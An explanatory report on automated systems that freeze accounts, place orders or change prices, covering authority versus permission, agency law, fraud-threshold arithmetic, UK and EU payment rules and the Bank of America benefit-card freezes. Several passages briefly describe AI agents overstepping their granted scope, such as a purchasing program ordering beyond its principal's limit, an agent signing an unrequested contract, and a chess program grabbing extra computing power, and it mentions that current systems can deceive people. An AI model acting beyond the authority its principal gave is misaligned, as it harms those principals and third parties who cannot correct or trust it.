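# AI systems that freeze payments, redirect goods, change prices or run workflows without clear authority

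## What it means for an automated system to act with authority

Banks, retailers, carriers and software firms run automated systems that act as well as advise. A fraud system can freeze a bank account, a stock system can order goods, a routing system can send a shipment to another depot, and a pricing program can change what the next customer pays. Some of these systems apply rules that a programmer wrote, and others run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Either kind can leave an account holder unable to pay the rent, cause a supplier to start making parts, or send a customer's parcel to the wrong city.

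When an employee freezes a payment or changes a price, one can usually find out who gave them the authority to do so. Authority is the right to take an action that binds or affects others, granted by a law, a contract or a person entitled to grant it. The person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts is its principal. The organisation that puts the system to work and connects it to accounts, orders, prices or records is its deployer. A bank that runs its own fraud filter is both principal and deployer. When a shopper uses a software firm's buying assistant, the shopper is the principal and the firm is the deployer.

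### Authority and permission

Suppose the parts manager of a small factory may approve orders of up to 10,000 dollars, and she sets up a purchasing program under her own login. The ordering software accepts orders of any size from that login. The program then orders 60,000 dollars' worth of brake discs, with no stolen password or software failure involved. It had permission to place the order, meaning that the computer system technically let it, but it had no authority to do so, because the manager could not pass on a right she did not have herself.

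Permission can also be narrower than authority. If the factory's technicians had capped the login at 2,000 dollars, the program would have failed to place orders that the manager was entitled to make. That is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice because the order is rejected and someone asks why. When permission is broader than authority, the supplier sees an ordinary order and the manager sees nothing until the invoice arrives.

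Computer scientists draw much the same distinction for agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose their own steps and carry them out through software tools. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates the tools an agent can call from the actions it may take, and points out that access to a document need not include the right to send it to anyone. (The paper uses "authority" in a computing sense, for the resources a user or program may reach and the effects it may produce, where a lawyer would mean a right.) Spending limits do not solve this problem. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that may issue refunds up to a set sum. A refund below that sum passes the access check, but the check cannot determine whether this particular refund needed a manager's approval or the customer's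 consent.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people who manage the affairs of others can use their power for more purposes than the one for which they received it. Software tends to widen this long-standing gap between the power granted and its purpose. *AI Identity*, a 2026 paper on how agents prove who they are, describes a weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An agent that logs in to a server gains access to every tool on it, and so can gather permissions far beyond what any person meant to grant. Narrower permissions would help, but somebody has to know in advance what the agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, asks industry how to give an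 agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

### From data to reversal

An automated action goes through seven stages: data, a score or plan, a trigger, the action, its effect on others, discovery and reversal. In the factory, the data is a stock count showing 40 brake discs. The plan is the program's forecast that the workshop will need 900. The trigger is the condition that starts an action without a further human decision, here any count below 50. The action is the order. Its effect on others begins when the supplier buys steel and turns down another customer. Discovery comes when a storeman finds a full pallet that nobody had scanned, and reversal is the attempt to cancel the order.

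A mistake can travel far partly because different people usually look after different stages. The storeman knows about the pallet but has never seen the trigger. Reversing an action also seldom undoes all its effects. The factory may get its money back, but the supplier has still bought the steel. Until someone discovers the mistake, the trigger keeps firing. The consultancy BCG observes that people's mistakes usually come to light before they have been repeated many times, while an agent could repeat the same one thousands of times before anyone stops it.

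A system's recommendation becomes an action when it takes effect without a person's approval. Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 payments, of which 300 are legitimate. If a clerk reviews each one and releases 250 of the legitimate payments, 50 customers have a legitimate payment blocked. If the bank lets the model's output trigger the block directly, 300 do, even though the model and its error rate are unchanged.

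A person may sign off on a decision that the system has, in substance, already made. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *UK's data protection reforms take effect* that human review is meaningful if the reviewer has the discretion to change the outcome rather than just rubber-stamping it. The UK's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. This is a small sample from one field, but reviewers in any field can come to rely too heavily on a system. Singapore's digital ministry, in *Singapore Launches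 New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, warns of this automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far.

A clerk brings restraint as well as a second look at the data. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) lists professional judgement, supervision, and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation as restraints on a trusted employee. An employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still decline because it looks wrong in the circumstances. Engineers can build some of these restraints into software, for instance by requiring a separate approval, but Shajari sees no straightforward equivalent for others, such as concern for one's career.

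Firms nevertheless have good reasons to let systems act without human approval. A card payment has to clear while the customer stands at the till, and a thief with access to an account can empty it overnight, when the fraud team has gone home. A supermarket chain reorders more lines each day than any buying department could check, and it loses sales if shelves are empty while orders wait for approval. People also make mistakes, and two clerks may treat the same customer differently. Kolt adds, from the economics of delegation, that an assistant who keeps coming back with questions takes up the principal's time, and past some point delegating is no longer worth it. In a survey by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 10 per cent of organisations reported having handed decision-making powers to AI, and respondents expected 35 per cent after three years. These are managers' own reports and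 forecasts, and BCG sells advice on the subject, so they are better evidence of intention than of practice. Speed can also make mistakes more damaging, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) acknowledges that software may err at a greater rate and cost than a person doing the same work.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

Systems differ in how they can surprise the people who run them. A fixed rule, such as "hold any transfer above 5,000 dollars to a new payee", does the same thing every time, so anyone who can read it can predict what it will do. Surprises come from cases its author did not think of (such as a deposit on a house), from wrong data, or from two rules that nobody tested together.

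A statistical classifier is harder to predict. Engineers train it on past cases, it gives each new case a score, and the deployer chooses the score that triggers an action. The possible actions are still few and known beforehand, such as freezing an account or leaving it alone, but the system can freeze accounts that the deployer didn't expect. If customers change their habits, the scores may shift even though nobody has changed the software. A false positive is a legitimate payment, customer or event that the system treats as a bad one, and every useful classifier produces some.

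An agent's actions can be surprising because it settles many of them as it works, whereas the people who build a rule or a classifier settle its possible actions before it runs. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with a chess program, an example from a standard textbook. If the program can perceive only the board and move only the pieces, it will try to win within the rules. With wider means, it might distract the opponent or grab extra computing power, while still pursuing the objective its programmer set. Business tasks resemble the second case, because people use agents so that they don't have to spell out the steps. Zhou and Zhang note that different routes to the same goal may touch different records and services, and that permission for one route need not cover another. It is therefore important to know an agent's scope, which is the set of actions allowed by the task as the principal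 gave it.

Many deployed systems combine these techniques. A classifier's score may set off a fixed rule, and an agent may then write to the customer about the result.

### Five failures of authority

An action can lack proper authority in several ways, and the remedies differ.

- Authority never granted: nobody entitled to do so ever allowed this sort of action. *A carrier's routing program starts sending late parcels through a foreign depot, although no contract or manager has ever let it take customers' goods abroad.*
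- Authority granted in vague terms: the principal allowed something, but the words do not settle whether they cover this action. *A shopkeeper tells an agent to "keep the shelves full", and it signs a two-year supply contract.*
- Authority exceeded: there was a limit, and the system went past it. *A pricing program that may cut prices by up to 20 per cent cuts one by 60.*
- Authority expired or withdrawn: the right came to an end and the system kept acting. *A customer cancels her standing order for coffee on Monday, and a purchase already in the queue goes out on Tuesday.*
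- Authority held, but used on wrong facts: the system had the right to act in cases of this type and mistook the case. *A bank's filter, which may freeze the accounts of people on a sanctions list, freezes the account of a man who shares a name with one of them.*

A freeze based on wrong facts is an error within authority. The bank was entitled to freeze listed people's accounts, and the man mistaken for one of them because of his name needed better matching, not narrower permissions on the system. Singapore's framework for agents makes a similar distinction. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, making an appointment for the wrong date is an erroneous action, while an unauthorised action is one outside the agent's permitted scope. The classification therefore depends heavily on what "permitted" means. If it means whatever the login allows, the 60,000-dollar order was in scope.

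Vague terms are probably the hardest case to judge, because no one can show that a system exceeded a limit that was never set. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what it may sell and to whom, or how it may advertise. The agent must either use some discretion or ask the user, and asking has the drawback that Kolt describes.

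The expiry of authority deserves more attention than it tends to get, because software may act on a decision some time after it was made. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved and queued. Before the order goes out, new evidence about the agent or the market leads to a lower trading limit, but a program that treats everything in the queue as already approved will send it anyway. Authority can also lapse without anyone explicitly withdrawing it. Sharp market swings may invalidate the assumptions on which a firm let the agent trade alone, even though the agent and its login haven't changed.

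Real cases often mix these types. The brake disc order, for example, exceeded the manager's limit and relied on a wrong stock count. If her instruction was only to keep enough parts in the building, it was also vague. A cap on the login would have stopped the order, a correct count would have made it unnecessary, and a clearer instruction might have made it smaller.

### Actual and apparent authority

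The law of agency governs what happens when a representative acts for someone else, the principal, and it has a developed vocabulary for these questions. (An "agent" here is a person or a company, not a program.) Under the standard American text, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a representative has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This can include details that nobody mentioned. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer hands an assistant an urgent document at three in the afternoon that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays 150 dollars for a courier when the post would have cost 75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, given the hurry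 and the lack of instructions. Actual authority can also lapse without the principal saying anything, if circumstances change so much that the representative should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something a principal did, that someone may act for that principal. Desai and Riedl argue that without some such rule, a principal could keep the profitable bargains and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with a representative. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006), Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, describes one case in which the court found apparent authority and one in which it did not. In the first, a record company let its representative hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the income from each recital. He hired them on the usual unconditional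 terms, and the court held the company to the bargain because the singers had no reason to suspect such a limit. In the second, a railway company sold scrap railcars to a man whose e-mail address carried another firm's name, and his cheque for almost 116,000 dollars bounced. The court refused to make that firm pay because an e-mail address shows some connection with a firm but very little about what its holder may buy.

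If the parts manager had placed the 60,000-dollar order herself, the supplier's claim against the factory might have succeeded despite her private limit. The legal reasoning is different when a program places the order. DeMott explains that a computer program cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and an unforeseen malfunction has the same consequences for the user as a malfunction in any other instrument. DeMott made this comparison in 2006, and Kolt objects to the view that software merely follows its program, since current systems can deceive and manipulate people. His objection is relevant to how such systems should be governed, but it does not make them legal persons. Desai and Riedl also regard AI agents as tools, and they use agency law to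 identify harms that engineers should design against.

A system's "authority" is shorthand for a right that belongs to a person or an organisation. The system acts with authority when that person or organisation, its principal, had the right to take the action and gave the system a task that covers it. Courts have begun to consider the separate question of who pays when either condition is not met.

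## How a fraud score becomes a frozen account

When a bank freezes an honest customer's account, it has usually made a mistake but acted within its authority. Its contract with the customer and several laws let it stop money that looks suspicious, and some of those laws require it to. How often it stops an honest customer's money depends on how rare fraud is and how suspicious a payment must look before the system acts.

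### From a payment to a freeze

The bank starts by feeding its model features, which are facts about a payment. Suppose a customer who usually spends £40 at a time sends £3,000 to a new payee at two in the morning, from a phone the bank has not seen before. The amount, the hour, the payee and the phone are features. The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), a summary of a webinar with two consultants, lists data on the transaction, payer, account and payee, along with signals from the customer's device and online session.

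Criminals can imitate many of these signals. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Pushes Banks to Rethink ID Verification* (2026) quotes a payments executive who worries most about "fake normal behavior", such as bots that type at a human pace and stay logged in for long periods. Honest customers can also be mistaken for impostors. The same article reports, only as an allegation, that Pope Leo XIV's bank in Chicago hung up on him when he called from Rome to change his phone number.

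The model turns the features into a score. Some models give a probability, and others give a number that only ranks payments from less to more suspicious. A bank can convert a ranking score into a probability by checking what share of past payments with the same score were fraudulent. The bank chooses the threshold score that triggers a freeze.

When a score is above the threshold, the bank can act in several ways. A hold delays one payment. A block disables a card or another payment method until the customer passes a check. A freeze stops the customer from using any of the money in the account, and a closure ends the account. A hold on a £3,000 transfer still lets the customer buy food, but a freeze may not. Resolver's *Barclays froze my account over £5* (2026) gives one man's version of such a freeze. He received a £5 payment, and more than two weeks later, shortly after his wages had arrived,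 he lost access to everything in his current account.

The bank then tells the customer what it has done, and an employee or an automated check decides whether to lift the restriction. This can take a minute if the customer only has to answer a text message. It took about 38 days in a case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. Metro Bank had blocked a business's account and asked the business to show that it was entitled to a payment. The business sent emails, an invoice and a land transfer form, but Metro Bank said it also needed the sending bank to confirm that the payment was legitimate. The business complained that it could not trade in the meantime.

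### Why most flagged payments can be honest

In this invented example, a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 5,000 (1 in 2,000) are fraudulent and 9,995,000 are honest. The bank's filter catches 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest payments. The table compares this filter with a better one that catches just as much fraud but flags only 0.05 per cent of honest payments.

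| | 0.5% of honest payments flagged | 0.05% of honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Frauds missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest payments flagged | 49,975 | about 4,998 |
| Precision (share of flags that are fraud) | 7.4% | about 44% |

The bank could truthfully advertise that the weaker filter clears 99.5 per cent of honest payments, yet 93 per cent of the payments it flags are honest. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 1,999 to 1, so even the 0.5 per cent that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the frauds caught. If the filter caught all 5,000 frauds and still flagged 49,975 honest payments, its precision would rise only from 7 to 9.1 per cent.

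Cutting the false flags to a tenth does far more, but it is hard. A bank can flag fewer honest payments by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more fraud. To keep catching 80 per cent of the fraud with fewer false flags, it needs a better model or better data.

The phrase "false-positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics it means the share of honest payments that the filter flags, 0.5 per cent in the example. People in the industry sometimes use it for the share of flags that are false, 93 per cent for the same filter. A supplier's figure therefore means little unless the supplier says what it is a percentage of.

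A low rate of false flags per payment can also add up to a high rate per customer. If false flags fell at random, a customer who made 300 payments a year would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one with the weaker filter and a 14 per cent chance with the better one. In practice they probably don't fall at random. Someone who travels often, works at night or sends money abroad will look unusual again and again, while someone with steadier habits may never be flagged.

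### Where to set the threshold

Missed frauds and wrong freezes both do harm, and a simple calculation shows how to weigh them. Let *H* be the harm of freezing an honest customer's account, *L* the loss that the bank prevents by freezing when there really is a fraud, and *p* the probability that the payment is fraudulent. If the bank freezes, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*, because the freeze is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If it does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. Freezing is better when

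*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fraud costs £1,000 and a wrong freeze does £200 of harm. The threshold is 200/1,200, or 16.7 per cent. At that threshold, the bank freezes five honest customers for every fraud it stops, and the £1,000 of harm to those customers equals the loss it prevents.

On these figures, if the bank froze an account for every payment the weaker filter flagged, it would prevent £4 million of fraud and do about £10 million of harm to honest customers. With the better filter, the harm would fall to about £1 million. The bank could still use the weaker filter, because precision is an average over all the flagged payments. Some may have a 60 per cent chance of being fraudulent and others a 1 per cent chance, so the bank could raise its threshold and freeze accounts only for the more suspicious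 payments.

It could also choose a milder action, such as a one-hour hold. If the hold gives the bank time to check and costs an honest customer only £10, its threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If closing an account does £2,000 of harm, the threshold for closure is 67 per cent. A single threshold for every action would therefore be too high for holds or too low for closures.

The formula assumes that a freeze takes effect at once, prevents the whole loss, and does no harm to a customer who is the victim of a fraud. It also treats *H* as the same for everybody, though a freeze that may be a nuisance to someone with savings at another bank can mean missed rent for someone with one account and no savings.

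### Who bears the cost of a wrong freeze

A bank that looks only at its own costs will use a different threshold. Suppose it bears £20 of the £200 of harm from a wrong freeze, in staff time and the occasional lost customer, but the full £1,000 of a fraud. Its threshold is then 20/1,020, or about 2 per cent, and it will accept up to 50 wrong freezes to stop one fraud. The weaker filter now costs the bank about £1 million and saves it £4 million, so careful, well-meaning staff could choose it even though the bank and its customers together lose about £6 million.

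Compensation can be small. Metro Bank offered one customer a further £200 after accepting that it could have shown more understanding during its checks on his account, according to a Financial Ombudsman Service decision. One case cannot establish a typical figure, but it illustrates how *H* for the customer and *H* for the bank can differ.

The bank's share of the fraud loss matters just as much. If it bore £20 of the £200 harm from a wrong freeze and only £100 of the £1,000 fraud loss, its threshold would be 16.7 per cent, the same as for everyone together. Duties to refund victims lower the bank's threshold by raising its share of the loss. The Paypers, citing the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, reports that customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024. A bank that bears the other 15 per cent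 of the £1,000 loss, and £20 of the harm from a wrong freeze, has a threshold of 11.8 per cent. If a new law makes it refund the whole loss, its threshold drops to 2 per cent.

Since 7 October 2024, the UK has had a refund duty for authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the sending bank in the example would bear £500 and have a threshold of 3.8 per cent. The duty protects people who have lost their savings and gives banks a reason to look for fraud they might otherwise leave to their customers. But it raises only the cost of letting a fraud through, so a lawmaker who also wants fewer wrong freezes has to make those more expensive for the bank too.

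Bans on tipping off suspects can also prolong a freeze. Under the UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, bank staff can commit an offence if they reveal that they have reported a suspicion of money laundering and the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. This makes sense for criminals, who would move the money if warned. But an honest customer may learn only that the account is "under review", and so not know which document would clear the matter up. The freeze then lasts longer, and most of the extra harm falls on the customer. The bank also risks prosecution if it moves criminal money, which gives it another reason to freeze an account even when the probability of crime is low.

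### Where the authority comes from and how long it lasts

A bank's most common source of authority is its contract with the customer, which commonly lets it refuse payments and disable cards. These terms are subject to payment law. A UK bank that refuses a payment must tell the customer and give its reasons, unless another law forbids this, according to a policy note published by Addleshaw Goddard. A bank can also have a duty to stop payments. In a case about a £30,000 transfer, the Financial Ombudsman Service held that Metro Bank was obliged in 2023 to monitor accounts for fraud and scams.

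**Delays in the UK.** Banks normally have to carry out a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment has given them longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. They must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, explains that the whole delay can last up to four business days. If a customer orders a transfer on Monday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Tuesday and make its decision by Friday.

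The extra time is meant to let the bank contact the customer or others who may know more, according to the UK government's policy note on the draft regulations, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. The delay must be no longer than necessary, so the bank cannot keep holding the payment once it has its answer. FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the bank must tell the payer about the delay and can be liable to the payer for it. The power covers only outgoing payments and gives the bank no right to freeze the rest of the account.

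**Money laundering and sanctions.** The *Proceeds of Crime Act* allows much longer freezes. A bank that suspects it is holding criminal money can report this to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent to move it. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank must generally wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period by up to 186 days. A freeze under sanctions law lasts until the government removes the person from the list or issues a licence for a payment. If the bank has mistaken a customer for a listed person, the customer has to wait until the bank notices the error.

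For contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, UK banks must give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, and explain their reasons in detail. There are exceptions, including one for suspected serious crime, which may let a bank close an account much sooner. Decisions to close an account on that ground are the most likely to begin with an automated flag.

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to adopt the text on 19 November, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

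The Council of the EU's final compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), goes further than the British power to delay. A payer's bank would have to suspend a payment if it had "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If it let the payment through anyway, the customer would bear none of the loss unless the customer had acted fraudulently. The bank would also have to prove that it had followed the rule. This would raise the bank's *L* in the formula.

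Other provisions would instead limit the bank's power to block payments and cards. Neither an unusual order nor a mismatch between the payee's name and account number would be enough on its own to justify suspicion. The bank would normally have to tell the customer what information it needs and decide by the end of the next business day. If it blocked a card, it would have to give specific reasons, reconsider within two business days and unblock the card once those reasons no longer applied. Customers who wanted a card unblocked would be able to reach a human free of charge, at least during business hours.

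These protections have gaps. The bank need not notify a customer when another law forbids it, so a customer suspected of money laundering may not be told. The two-day deadline applies to payment instruments such as cards, while a freeze of the whole account under money-laundering law follows its own timetable. For instant transfers, the bank has no duty to ask the customer before it decides, and it must send notice of a refusal within ten seconds of receiving the order, so in practice software will have to make those decisions.

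Neither the British nor the EU standard specifies a probability. The FCA expects "reasonable grounds" to have an objective factual foundation, according to Better Regulation's *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document* (2024). A bank that stopped every payment with at least a 2 per cent chance of fraud would be wrong 49 times out of 50 at that threshold, and it might struggle to defend those decisions with only the score as evidence. Its case would be stronger if it could point to facts behind the score, such as the payee's account having received money from three other victims that week. The legal standard may therefore keep thresholds higher than a bank's own costs would suggest, provided that someone checks whether banks meet it.

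### When the freeze fails or comes too late

Holding back from freezing an account can also harm the customer. On 19 June 2026, Metro Bank texted Zoli Rutter, a businessman from Sussex, to ask whether a suspicious card payment of £90.90 was his. He replied that it was not. The bank texted back that it would freeze his account, but it blocked only that one payment. Criminals then made a series of payments of £90 to £200 each. The bank stopped some of them and froze the card the next day, by which time £14,244 had gone. The Guardian reported the case on 4 August under the headline *Metro Bank customer fights for £14,000 refund after AI-linked fraud*.

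At those amounts, the total implies between 70 and 160 successful payments. The payments were for credits for the chatbot Claude. Its maker, Anthropic, blamed a coordinated gang and said it had no evidence of a leak from its systems. Anthropic later refunded Rutter. Metro Bank, which had given him a temporary refund, offered £300 in compensation and said it had taken steps to prevent delays in blocking cards.

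Metro Bank pointed out that Rutter had made genuine payments to the same company before. A familiar payee normally makes a payment look safer, as does a small amount. Small payments can also mislead a bank about how much is at stake. If a wrong freeze does £200 of harm, the formula gives a threshold of 57 per cent when the bank weighs that harm against a single payment of £150, but 1.4 per cent when it weighs it against the £14,000 that may follow. A system that judges each payment separately will therefore act too late against a thief who takes many small sums.

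Once Rutter had answered "no", however, the threshold hardly mattered, because the bank had as clear a sign of fraud as it was likely to get. It had the authority to freeze the account and had said it would, but it failed to carry out the freeze. The message may have made things worse, because a customer who believes his account is frozen has little reason to ring the bank. A bank can guard against this by sending the message only after its system confirms that the freeze is in place.

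A customer's answer to a security check can also mislead a bank. Which?'s *How I lost £18,000 to digital wallet scammers* describes how criminals posing as bank staff persuaded 25-year-old Alexandru to share a passcode that let them add his Revolut card to their own phone. Revolut's systems blocked attempted purchases at a cryptocurrency exchange, a pawnbroker and the department store Selfridges. Alexandru still believed he was protecting his account, so he confirmed his identity in the app, and the criminals spent £16,210 at Selfridges and £2,238 online. Revolut refused to refund most of it because he had shared the passcode and confirmed his identity several times. Which? argues that a more direct intervention would have been much more likely to help him than another request in the app.

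### What banks measure

UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, put losses from authorised push payment fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19 per cent, according to Seers in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*. The rise followed the refund duty, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the duty caused it. In the European Economic Area, the two European authorities counted €4.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024, up 17 per cent.

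Figures for prevented fraud are less reliable. UK Finance reported that banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024. Banks supply these figures themselves, and a blocked payment leaves no loss to confirm that it was fraudulent. If an honest customer gives up on a blocked purchase and pays with another bank's card, the first bank may record the blocked payment as prevented fraud.

Banks seldom publish their false-positive rates, which are also hard to measure. A bank may count a flag as false when the customer confirms the payment, but Alexandru confirmed his identity while criminals were spending his money. A more reliable method is to let a small random sample of flagged payments through and see which ones customers later report as fraud. The bank must then accept some preventable losses and wait for victims to notice the fraud.

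## Wrongful automated freezes and why they lasted

Without published false-positive rates, most of what outsiders know about wrongful freezes comes from cases serious enough for a regulator, court or government to step in. Among the best documented are Bank of America's freezing of unemployment benefit cards in 2020 and 2021, the automated fraud findings of Michigan's unemployment agency between 2013 and 2015, and Thailand's suspension of suspected "mule" accounts in September 2025. These cases help explain why an honest person's money can stay out of reach long after the original mistake, but they can't show how common wrongful freezes are, because systems that work well rarely attract an investigation. Evidence from 2026 is thinner. For example, the only source for the Barclays customer's complaint about the £5 payment is the customer himself.

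### Bank of America's fraud filter

The fullest account of a mass freeze is the *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement between Bank of America and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for household finance. The bank admitted only the facts that gave the regulator jurisdiction. It neither admitted nor denied the other findings, and no court tested them.

During the pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment benefits through prepaid debit cards. Each state decided who was eligible and sent the money, and the bank issued the cards and ran the accounts. US unemployment reached 14.7 per cent in April 2020, and millions of people applied for benefits.

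Thieves also tried to steal the money. When a cardholder reported a transfer she had not made, the law required the bank to investigate in good faith and give her an answer, normally within ten business days. The bank could take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it credited her with the disputed sum in the meantime. Until late September 2020, bank staff might compare the location of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home and habits, look at footage from the cash machine, or contact her for more information.

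Reports of theft surged in the summer of 2020. The CFPB acknowledged in its press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, that a significant number of criminals had obtained benefits and then falsely reported them stolen. The bank therefore had good reason to look for fraud among the claims.

On 28 September 2020, the bank began running every customer's theft report through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected the claim without investigating and froze the account. The cardholder could not use the benefits already in the account, and the bank refused to accept new benefit payments into it. A customer who reported a $500 theft could therefore lose both the $500 and access to the rest of her money in the account.

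The CFPB did not publish the indicators, but it described the filter as "a simple set of flags" and did not mention machine learning. According to the CFPB, the bank knew or should have known that some of the matches would be wrong. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which the volume made "unmanageable", but it went ahead without one.

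It relied on the filter alone to reject claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB counted about 188,000 rejected claims from people it classed as wrongly denied. The agency did not report how many false claims the filter correctly stopped, so outsiders cannot calculate the filter's precision.

Around the start of October 2020, the bank also applied the filter to claims that California cardholders had filed since April and that its staff had already investigated and paid with permanent credits. It reversed more than 11,000 of those credits. Until at least December 2021, it corrected a reversal only if the cardholder asked it to reconsider.

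A technical or procedural fault then added another delay. From 4 October to 2 December, the bank failed to freeze the accounts that the filter had flagged. When it discovered this, it froze them together on about 17 December, except those where a cardholder's request for reconsideration was pending or had succeeded. Some of the people whose accounts it froze had reported a theft ten weeks earlier. The bank could have used that time to examine their accounts individually, but it still acted on the filter's results alone.

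### A release route through an overloaded agency

In California, the bank's rejection letters mentioned suspicious activity but not the freeze. From December 2020, the bank sent a second letter several days after freezing an account. Some cardholders never received one and might learn of the freeze only when their card failed at a till.

People who rang the bank spent hours a day on the phone. Call-centre staff cut them off, transferred them or gave them wrong information. Staff wrongly said that California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had ordered the freeze, which sent people to EDD to overturn a decision the bank had made. The bank had not told EDD about the filter beforehand, although the two had met dozens of times that summer.

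Until 17 March 2021, the bank also generally required California cardholders to prove their identity again through EDD before it would lift a freeze. In July 2020, according to the CFPB, EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or almost 4,800 per employee. In August, it was answering and resolving only 1 per cent of calls. If that rate had continued into the autumn and every call had had the same chance of success, a cardholder would have needed 100 calls on average, and more than a third of callers would have had no success in their first 100.

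The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints of particular hardship reached its executives through a legislator, a legal aid group, a private lawyer or the media. It could evidently restore access without sending a cardholder to EDD.

Cardholders went weeks, and in some cases months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills or had to pay late fees, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. The harm can grow the longer a freeze lasts. A missed payment in the first week may lead to a late fee, but someone who misses rent several times can lose their home. A calculation that assigns a fixed cost to each wrong freeze, like the threshold formula earlier, would not account for this growth.

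### Why the change from freeze to block mattered

On 18 March 2021, the bank began to block cards instead of freezing accounts. Cardholders still could not pay at a till with a blocked card, but the bank would now lift the block once they verified their identity with it directly.

The filter and its errors remained the same. Until 8 June 2021, the bank kept using it to reject claims without an investigation. An honest cardholder who passed the identity check could therefore spend her benefits again but would still be missing the money the thief had taken.

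This change suggests that the process for lifting restrictions caused much of the harm. The bank made wrongful restrictions easier to lift without making the filter more accurate. The regulator published no comparison of how long freezes and blocks lasted, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But the change weakens any defence based on the volume of claims, which may explain why the bank struggled to investigate each one but not why an honest customer had to go through an overloaded state agency.

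The regulator's later case against U.S. Bank, which also ran unemployment cards, concerned the same problem. U.S. Bank adopted new criteria for freezing cards in the summer of 2020. According to *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, the regulator found that the bank had not given eligible cardholders adequate means to verify their identities and regain access in time. It also found that the bank had investigated reports of unauthorised transfers too slowly. Banking Dive puts the cost to the bank at $20.7 million. U.S. Bank defended the freezes as an anti-fraud measure after a 40-fold increase in the state benefits it had to distribute. That increase may justify freezing more cards, but a bank that does so also needs more staff to restore access.

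### What Bank of America paid, and whether the order still applies

Bank of America's penalties totaled $225 million. The CFPB imposed $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the other $125 million the same day (OCC, 2022).

The CFPB's order forbids the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an unemployment card account solely because of an automated fraud filter's result. The bank must consider all relevant information, including its own records. It must also let California cardholders verify their identity directly with it, including in person at a branch, unless the law or EDD requires otherwise.

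The bank must repay the disputed transfers that it wrongly refused to cover and pay each affected customer a lump sum for the financial harm caused by the time without access. Anyone who lost more than the lump sum can submit evidence to an independent administrator. When it announced the order, the CFPB estimated that redress would total hundreds of millions of dollars. As described earlier, a bank otherwise bears little of the harm from a wrong freeze, and the lump sum makes it pay for the time that customers spend without access.

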